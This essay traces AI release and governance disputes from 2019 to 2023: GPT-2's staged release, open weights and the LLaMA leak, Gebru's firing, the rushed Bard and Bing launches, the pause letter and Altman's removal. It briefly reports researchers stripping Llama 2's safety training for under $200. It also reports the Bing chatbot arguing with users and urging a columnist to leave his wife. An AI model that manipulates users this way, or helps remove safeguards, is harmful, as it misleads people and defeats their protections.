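OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use models like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. The company withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, and released a version less than a tenth of the size. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It expected others to reproduce GPT-2 eventually, but hoped to limit who could do so at first and to give the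 field time to discuss what to publish.

In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss the matter again in six months. In May it announced a staged release.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had published | OpenAI's position at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Feared deceptive and abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | Thought many groups could already train something similar |
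| August | 774 million | Had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

OpenAI also shared the larger versions privately with four universities and research institutes. It published the findings in blog posts and in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), a report led by OpenAI researcher Irene Solaiman.

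Researchers at Cornell tested whether readers believed text written by GPT-2. In one group, 72% judged its articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure OpenAI reported reflects a human and a model working together. In a later survey, readers rated the credibility of the 355-million-parameter version 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small last increase made it more inclined to publish the full model. But it had already released the 774-million version, so it was judging only the risk the full model would add. Vaughan found the same kind of reasoning at NASA, where each accepted step became the baseline for judging the next, though OpenAI did look for harm between steps.

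A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that extremists could use the resulting model to produce propaganda for each ideology. The research did not establish whether they were likely to do so.

OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. On a website with a million posts by people and 10,000 by GPT-2, a detector that classified both kinds correctly 95% of the time would catch 9,500 of the GPT-2 posts and wrongly flag 50,000 human ones. At 99.9% accuracy, the lower end of what OpenAI thought a working system would need, it would wrongly flag 1,000.

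The company looked for misuse and found people discussing spam and phishing, but no working code or real cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

### The researchers' objections

Howard (2019) reports in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic specialists in language processing reacted mostly with hostility. Many thought OpenAI was after publicity. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists before the announcement, on condition that they publish at an agreed time. The Next Web describes this as normal practice, but also as the reason so many alarming headlines appeared together. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, wrote in a tweet reproduced by Packt Hub that withholding the model made the work look more important, prevented replication and let OpenAI talk about saving the world.

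In a post carried by Zeus News, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton found it plausible that OpenAI's staff were genuinely concerned, but noted the company's habit of promoting immature work through its blog. He also thought GPT-2 was ordinary progress that dozens of laboratories could match in a month or two.

OpenAI's Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage replied that they weren't highly confident good uses would outweigh bad ones, VentureBeat reported. Their colleague Nick Cammarata said that, in his experience, people who first favoured release tended to soften after thinking through the benefits and the safety concerns, although he regretted what hobbyists and start-ups could no longer build. OpenAI may also have wanted attention, but if it had wanted only headlines, it would have had little reason to spend the next nine months on partner studies.

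In a Verge article copied by The Lowdown Blog (2019), Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, objected that withholding such models put academics "at a big disadvantage" because few universities could afford to train them. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that others could not verify results without the model. He also thought secrecy was the wrong defence against deception. He argued that Photoshop did little lasting damage because everyone learned that photographs could be fake, and he expected people to become sceptical of machine-written text in the same way.

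Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that people can't easily learn to distrust text, because they communicate almost everything through language. He argued that websites could verify every user, or people could listen only to those they already trusted, but either would make the internet much less useful. The two men were closer than the titles of their articles suggest, since Zelikman conceded that governments and large companies could build their own copies, and Zhang would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date.

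The delay could work only if other groups held back too, and at first several did. The start-up Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, working with the University of Washington, adopted similar staged releases. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate who had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy, decided against publishing it after talking to OpenAI and others, and it turned out to be much weaker than the original. But in August two recent master's graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy made with roughly $50,000 of free cloud computing. They and their colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being hard to replicate. Most groups had cooperated, perhaps because they had little to gain from being first to publish, but they had no means of punishing those that didn't, and one small team could end the arrangement.

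### Which fears came true

After November 2019 anyone could download the full GPT-2, and no flood of fake news followed. Although successful deception can go unnoticed, this is stronger evidence against the original warning than the quiet months before the full release, when few people had the model. Critics were right that the model itself was not especially dangerous. Lipton expected replication to take one or two months, but a public copy of the same size took six.

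OpenAI was more accurate about the direction of the technology. People later used stronger models for phishing, spam and propaganda, and since 2024 OpenAI has reported covert influence campaigns that used its products. Jack Clark, who had defended the decision as OpenAI's policy director, returned to it in a 2024 essay. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him comparing such forecasts to financial trading, where one can be right about what will happen and wrong about when. By then, training a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20. Clark warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, but still wanted governments to monitor AI systematically. A developer can avoid part of the forecasting problem by waiting for direct evidence of danger, which Anthropic had when it withheld its Mythos model in 2026.

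### From publishing papers to controlling access

OpenAI had called its plan "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers who find a software flaw often tell the manufacturer before the public. Its critics borrowed from the same field when they argued that defenders need to study an attack. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) doubted that either side could rely on the comparison with computer security.

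In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, publication helps attackers more when they can use the knowledge and would not otherwise have had it. It helps defenders more when a defence exists and they can spread it easily. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user. There is no similar fix for people's trust in a familiar voice, which criminals had recently exploited by using AI to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would increase misuse more often in AI than in computer security.

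They also rejected the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and said researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a sensible way to choose a norm, but it gives a company little guidance once a rival has ignored it. They also set aside the benefits of openness unrelated to security, such as faster science and outside scrutiny of laboratories, which were Anandkumar and Zhang's main concerns.

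OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 with no blog post or media campaign, according to Gwern's *Scaling hypothesis*. In June it began offering selected users access through a programming interface, which let it withhold the weights and charge for use. Shevlane considers this the most radical departure from scientific publishing among the new arrangements he studied, and the one that gave the laboratory the most responsibility for a model's effects on society.

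Restricting access now served both safety and revenue, so outsiders could no longer tell OpenAI's motive from the restriction alone. Openness could also serve a commercial purpose. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, reproduced by Willison (2026), chief executive Sam Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding.

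Restricted access also raised the question of who should choose outside testers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose them. Auditors who depend on a developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results.

### Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI

OpenAI announced in December 2020 that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. He founded Anthropic the following year with a group that included his sister Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. The Amodeis and Clark were three of the seven people credited with the GPT-2 announcement. Kaplan and McCandlish had led the scaling-law paper that helped justify much larger models.

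Accounts differ on why Amodei's group left OpenAI. OpenAI said at the time that the group wanted to do more research and less product development. Journalists often blamed the company's commercial turn after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Amodei denied this in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, pointing out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3. He said that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that he had wanted to pursue his own idea of careful AI development with people he trusted. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) describes a more bitter dispute, in which Amodei's group distrusted Altman and thought OpenAI was hurrying GPT-3 to customers.

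These accounts are partly compatible, since someone can favour selling a model and still distrust the person deciding when to sell it. They come mostly from people with a stake in how the split looks. The departures fit Hirschman's expectation that the most worried members leave first. But Anthropic's founders thought they needed their own frontier models to do useful safety research, so their departure left OpenAI with a new competitor as well as fewer internal critics.

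### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

At Google, the conflict concerned a paper that questioned scaling, led by the linguist Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) argued that ever-larger training sets absorb prejudice and become too big for anyone to document. It also warned that training uses a great deal of energy, and that readers tend to see meaning in fluent text that a system has only strung together by probability. It urged developers to weigh these problems before building anything larger.

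In November 2020 Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet certain conditions. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising the company's treatment of staff from under-represented groups. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and cited her email to the internal group.

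Gebru said that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, told staff that she had resigned. He said the paper left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that she had submitted it for internal review a day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks. Colleagues replied that nearly half of Google's papers were submitted with a day's notice or less. Gebru had offered to leave under certain conditions at a later date, but Google ended her employment at once, so "fired" seems the better description. Google's motive is harder to establish because managers were objecting to the paper and to her email at the same time.

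About 2,700 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders signed a letter demanding an explanation and a commitment to academic freedom. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the distrust the episode had caused, but the company did not reinstate Gebru. In February 2021 it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company. Samy Bengio, who managed both women, resigned in April. The staff organised, as Zald and Berger's theory would predict for scarce, skilled workers, but they could not get the decision reversed, and Gebru's threat to leave had given Google a way to end the argument.

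### Google's unreleased chatbots

Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer helped build Google's chatbot Meena, which the company described in a 2020 paper, and its successor, LaMDA. They wanted the public to be able to use them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that executives refused repeatedly, saying at least once that the system did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asked the two to stay but did not promise a release. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters.

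Hirschman's theory also applies when advocates of release leave, and Google lost two of its strongest. It rehired them in 2024 through a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, which also licensed Character.AI's technology. Families have since sued Character.AI over harm to teenagers who used its chatbots, and in November 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with them.

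## 2022 to October 2023: ChatGPT, leaked weights and the pause letter

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, a year after Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer left Google because it would not release their chatbot. Within months, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Microsoft and Google both launched chatbots before the end of March 2023, although some of their staff had warned in writing about the risks.

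### Google lowers its bar

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said the company considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its developer conference in May 2022, before ChatGPT came out. He said it decided against the release after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy inside the company. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports his account and Google's reply that his concerns lacked merit. Google offered the public only a limited demonstration.

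The people involved give different reasons for Google's caution. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the internal version was "a lot more toxic" and that a search company had a higher bar for quality (The Mainstream, *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch*). Jeff Dean also mentioned wrong answers and safety problems (Hindustan Times, *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because*, 2026). Thibault Sottiaux, who worked at Google DeepMind before moving to OpenAI, said that DeepMind had a similar product a year before ChatGPT and that Google shelved it for fear of competing with its own search engine (IT之家, *谷歌曾比ChatGPT早一年做出AI聊天机器人？*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, a former Google executive, said about half his colleagues had been sceptics who worried about both safety and the search business (Windows Central). Suleyman's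 account seems the most believable, since Pichai has a reputation to protect and Sottiaux works for a rival.

Google's standards changed within weeks of a competitor's release. Pichai ordered AI products, and the company's agenda changed in nine days, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, took the message to the executives who reviewed sensitive technology. Jen Gennai, who ran the Responsible Innovation group, told her staff that Walker had asked the executives for their concerns and added, "Let's get in line." Her remark was recorded, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a *New York Times* report.

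Google scored products on their readiness for release. In December, Gennai told her group that child safety still had to score 100%, but that 80 or 85% might be enough for "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias. Leaders also thought the public would forgive more if Google called its products experiments. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that one worker who tried the chatbot, Bard, found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message in which an employee called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it.

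In March two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the launch of Bard. People familiar with the process said that she removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai said that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks to the list. She also said that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that senior leaders had made the decision. Google released Bard to some users on 21 March. Some employees thought that the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

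Vaughan's theory of slow drift fits this case poorly, because Google's leaders lowered their standards for release openly and quickly, and the main change was in the competition. Pichai later said he had been glad to see ChatGPT because the window for such releases had shifted, according to Infobae's *Sundar Pichai lo admite* (2026).

### Microsoft and the Bing chatbot

In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided that OpenAI's technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. In October Microsoft cut its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles, to about seven people, down from about 30 in 2020.

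Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes a recording in which John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice president, told the team that Microsoft's leaders wanted OpenAI's models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider the cut to the team, he said the pressures remained the same. Microsoft laid off the team's remaining members in March 2023. It kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said it had more people working on responsible AI than before.

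Microsoft had less to lose than Google. It told investors that each percentage point of the search market it won from Google would be worth $2 billion a year. Google depended on search advertising, and an analyst quoted by Fortune (2023) pointed out that wrong answers are bad for a search engine.

Ethicists and other staff at Microsoft warned in 2022 that the company's planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking. OpenAI, which supplied the model, also advised Microsoft to slow down and train it further, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. Microsoft still launched the chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, using a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released to the public. The chatbot argued with early users and tried to persuade Kevin Roose, a *New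 York Times* columnist, to leave his wife for it.

In Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, the company said that 71% of ratings of Bing's answers were positive. It blamed the strange behaviour on chats of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model, and on the model's tendency to copy the user's tone. It also argued that developers could not build such a product in the laboratory alone. That is reasonable as a general point, but OpenAI had warned Microsoft about bizarre responses beforehand, so Microsoft did not need a public trial to learn of this one. It soon limited chats to five questions, as described in Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?*

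A month later Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, told colleagues in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things they could fix later. Microsoft could fix Bing because it controlled the computers that ran the model. Meta lost that kind of control over one of its models that spring.

### LLaMA and the argument over open weights

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights to approved researchers, arguing that few could afford to train such models and that this held back work on bias and misinformation. On 3 March a user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download them. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta told CyberScoop that its approach still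 balanced "responsibility and openness". Within two weeks hobbyists had the smallest version running on a laptop, and Stanford researchers had spent less than $600 training it to follow instructions.

The US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta in June 2023. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Hawley's office, describes the company's vetting of researchers as apparently minimal. According to MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release*, the senators compared how ChatGPT and LLaMA responded when asked to write a letter posing as someone's son and asking for money. ChatGPT refused, while LLaMA wrote it. The comparison was a little unfair, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests, while LLaMA was a research model without that training. But Meta could no longer add refusals to the copies that other people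 held.

Supporters of open models saw the Senate letter to Meta as intimidation. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, said in R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* that officials found open models harder to control and that companies selling closed models would like the competition to disappear.

Meta went further in July and published the weights of Llama 2 for commercial use. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence, which excluded Meta's largest rivals. Meta delayed one of the Llama 2 models because it had not had time to test its safety properly. On 29 September the campaigner Holly Elmore organised a small protest outside Meta's San Francisco office, where protesters accused the company of "irreversible proliferation". A few weeks later, researchers at the non-profit Palisade Research reported that they could remove the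 safety training from a Llama 2 chat model for under $200 without losing its general abilities.

The arguments for open weights support different amounts of openness. Scrutiny requires that researchers can examine a model, but the public does not need a copy. However, LLaMA's leak suggests that weights shared with many researchers are unlikely to stay private. Researchers could instead test a model on the developer's computers, but the developer would then control what they saw. Arguments about competition and affordable access require wide publication, because a start-up cannot safely build a business on a model that its rival can switch off. Even published weights leave much about a model hidden. Meta, for example, did not publish Llama 2's training data.

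Opponents replied that a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a published model, and that anyone can strip out its safeguards. In 2023 the known harm from LLaMA was modest. One user set up a chatbot on Discord with the leaked model, and others asked it racist questions. Meta's early releases look defensible in hindsight, mainly because those models could not do much damage, but a company that publishes each new model has to judge the danger correctly every time.

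### What the pause letter asked for

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter about training rather than release. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" immediately and for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly.

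Developers and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Systems that followed the rules should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This standard would have required developers to prove that their systems were safe, as NASA normally required before the argument over launching Challenger.

The letter's threshold was vague because it gave no measure of power. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training compute, so a rival could not have known when it had reached the limit. Nine days later, Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) referred to models "larger" than GPT-4, which is a different test. The FAQs also said the pause did not cover other research or products already on sale. In practice, OpenAI would have had to stop at once, while most of its competitors could have continued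 until they caught up. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 instead used a numerical threshold, requiring companies to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations.

OpenAI had written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit growth in the computing power they used. The pause letter quoted this passage and added, "That point is now." The two sides therefore disagreed more about when limits would be justified than about whether they ever could be.

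The institute lists 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Pranksters also added false names at first, including Sam Altman's. Emad Mostaque, head of the image-generation company Stability AI, signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that four weeks after the letter appeared, Musk was raising money for his own AI company.

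No major developer announced a pause in the next six months.

| Month in 2023 | What companies did |
|---|---|
| April | Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Google merged its two main AI laboratories |
| May | Google released PaLM 2 and said that a larger project, Gemini, was in training. Microsoft announced an AI assistant for Windows |
| July | Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2, and Musk launched xAI |
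| September | Anthropic published a policy that committed it to pause if its models outgrew its safeguards |

OpenAI may have nearly complied with the pause letter by accident, though outsiders could not check. Google is the clearest case of a developer ignoring the request, because it later reported that the largest version of Gemini beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Google and Microsoft also told investors that their spending on infrastructure would rise, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft vs. Google and the Battle for AI Cloud Infrastructure*. Anthropic's September policy drew partly on the idea of a pause, but Anthropic set the conditions itself.

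### Wrong target, no enforcement, too little

The letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots" as evidence of the risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence". Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written the paper, objected publicly. They had warned in it against mistaking fluent text for intelligence, and they thought the letter encouraged that mistake. They said that real harm came from companies that exploited workers, took people's data, spread synthetic media and concentrated power. They wanted laws requiring companies to label machine-made content and document their training data.

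The letter did mention propaganda, lost jobs and liability, and "Stochastic Parrots" had urged developers to think before building larger models. But a pause in training would have left every existing product on sale, so it would have done little about the harms that Gebru and her colleagues listed. Their claim that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present problems has less support. In experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it with more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Legislators and journalists might respond differently because their time is limited.

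Andrew Ng, who had helped found one of Google's AI laboratories, argued that only governments could stop every team from scaling up, and he thought their intervention would be a mistake. As in the earlier payoff example, a voluntary pause also required each company to be fairly sure that the others had stopped. Mati, a writer on the forum LessWrong, thought that a pause by only a few laboratories would probably have done harm, but still wanted humanity to get better at coordinating a pause. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the *Guardian* that September that many corporate leaders had privately wanted to pause but felt trapped in a race.

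Ng's objection was strong in 2023 but may not always hold. Training a frontier model takes so many specialised chips that inspectors could plausibly find and monitor the largest runs. But no such inspectors existed, and six months was very little time to set up an inspection system.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. In *Time* he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his proposal, states would track chip sales, lower the limit on computing power as training methods improved, and if necessary destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. He expected the safety problem to take far longer than six months to solve. If he was right, a short pause would have achieved little, but his alternative needed far more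 enforcement than the pause, which Ng already thought unrealistic.

### Hinton's departure and the extinction statement

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, announced on 1 May 2023 that he had left Google after a decade. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, and that Google had acted very responsibly. In Hirschman's terms, he used exit to gain voice, but he used that voice to warn about the technology rather than to criticize Google. He had not signed the pause letter, and that week he told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic".

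On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Bengio, who had signed the pause letter. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed, although their companies were building the systems in question.

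The simplest explanation is that a chief executive could sign the extinction statement and carry on with the next training run, because it contained no demands and no deadline. The pause letter called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. This would also explain why Musk and Mostaque signed the letter, since neither ran a company with a model near that threshold. The extinction statement may also have helped the companies by making their products sound powerful and their leaders responsible.

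Cost can't be the whole explanation, because Hinton no longer worked for an AI company and thought the danger was real, yet signed only the statement. People who agreed about the risk could disagree about whether a pause would work, but they could all sign the one-sentence statement because it proposed no remedy. This resembles a method Pinch and Bijker describe, since the statement left each group free to interpret the problem in its own way.

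The statement did not settle what anyone should do about the risk. Less than a week before signing it, Altman had said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the EU's planned AI law. He withdrew the threat within days.

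## November 2023: the OpenAI board removes Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, less than six months after Sam Altman signed the statement on extinction, OpenAI's board fired him as chief executive. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him then left the board.

The directors said little about their reasons at the time. Most of the detail comes from *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The witnesses testified under oath, so their accounts are better evidence than the rumours of 2023. But they spoke roughly two years or more after the events, the lawyers chose the questions, and most witnesses had money or a reputation at stake.

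### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit. By 2017 they had decided they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk, one of the founders, left the board in 2018 after the others refused to give him control, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026). OpenAI created the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. By 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion in it, and employees also held shares.

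The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to shareholders. Neither Microsoft nor the employees could vote on who sat on the board, and the directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor. The bylaws also let a majority of directors remove a colleague from the board by signing a document, without a meeting or warning.

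Removing Altman required a majority of the board, which was difficult to get. The board had nine directors at the start of 2023, so a majority was five votes. Three directors left that year, which reduced it to four. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, held two of the six remaining seats, so all four of the other directors had to agree. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

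Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. In sworn testimony from October 2025, which *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces in part, he said he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

### From the vote to Altman's return

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026).

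On Friday the board told Altman on a video call that he was being dismissed, minutes before the dismissal took effect. The public announcement said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. Three senior researchers followed. Microsoft had received almost no notice of Altman's dismissal.

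On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the board had acted because of a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Investors were already pressing for Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, but a deadline passed without a deal.

That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and was very unhappy about the idea. He said the other directors were much more receptive, Toner most of all. He did not know which side had approached the other first. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

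Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between that evening and Monday morning. She told him that things looked "directionally very bad" and that the directors had explained to her why he could not be chief executive. Overnight the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch.

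On Monday Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team, and offered to take the rest of the staff. In a letter to the board, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow them unless the directors resigned. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed and publicly apologised for his part in the removal.

The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday night, and Altman returned as chief executive on Wednesday 22 November. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by the economist Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, who became chair. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at that point, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct.

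### What the directors had on Altman

Before the vote, the three directors who did not work at OpenAI had asked Sutskever for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. The memo's first page accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another.

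The memo is weaker than its length suggests. Murati supplied most, possibly all, of the screenshots, and Sutskever said it "didn't occur" to him to interview the other people the memo named. One passage claimed that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap. Sutskever has since come to see second-hand information as a reason to investigate further. When he testified, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Both could have given him a reason to soften his account, but he did not withdraw the accusations.

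Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board, a panel OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. In 2023, Microsoft said the panel reviewed the most capable models before their first release. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel, and testified that Altman's statement was untrue.

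The memo identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released it without a review, according to Piedmont Exedra's report from the trial. Sutskever admitted that he didn't know whether the panel had reviewed it, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. Murati's evidence therefore supports the charge that Altman misstated legal advice about a safety check, but does not establish that the check was skipped.

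Toner and McCauley were more concerned with whether the board could supervise Altman at all. Toner had set out several of her complaints in a May 2024 podcast, which Transformer partly transcribed in *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*.

| Allegation about Altman | Who made it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| He did not tell the board before launching ChatGPT | Toner, McCauley and a third former director, Shivon Zilis | Testimony from three people who were directors at the time |
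| He did not disclose that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund | Toner | First-hand about what the board heard, but on a podcast |
| He gave the board inaccurate information about safety procedures, more than once | Toner | The same |
| He lied to another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed | McCauley | Testimony. She knew her own wishes, but he was talking to someone else |
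| Two executives told the board of "psychological abuse" | Toner | Second-hand, though she said they supplied documents |

The ChatGPT complaint has the broadest support. Toner said she found out about ChatGPT from Twitter, and that this did not surprise her because the board was rarely well informed. Courtroom notes in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) record Zilis saying that the entire board had voiced extreme concern. Zilis has children with Musk, so she is hardly neutral, but on this point her account matches those of two people without that connection.

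### The test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told *The New York Times* in June 2024 that some colleagues believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the Deployment Safety Board's approval first, and that the panel did nothing to stop a wider launch after it learned of the tests. A Microsoft spokesman said the tests had used no OpenAI models, according to the NZ Herald's copy of the story.

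Microsoft later reversed its denial. In a letter to Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan attributed the reversal to Kokotajlo's disclosure and pressure from journalists (Warren and Trahan 2024). Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, also testified in 2026 that the test came before the panel's evaluation. She did not think the model itself was very dangerous, but she worried about the precedent because the company would need reliable procedures once its models became more powerful.

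Microsoft committed the breach, so it counts against Altman mainly if he kept it from the directors. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that the directors learned of it from an employee in a corridor, after a six-hour board meeting at which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the test among the warning signs that led to the removal, though nobody has shown that it was the decisive one.

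### Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. It treated Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot Claude as a costly and therefore credible sign of restraint, and criticised the rush that followed ChatGPT.

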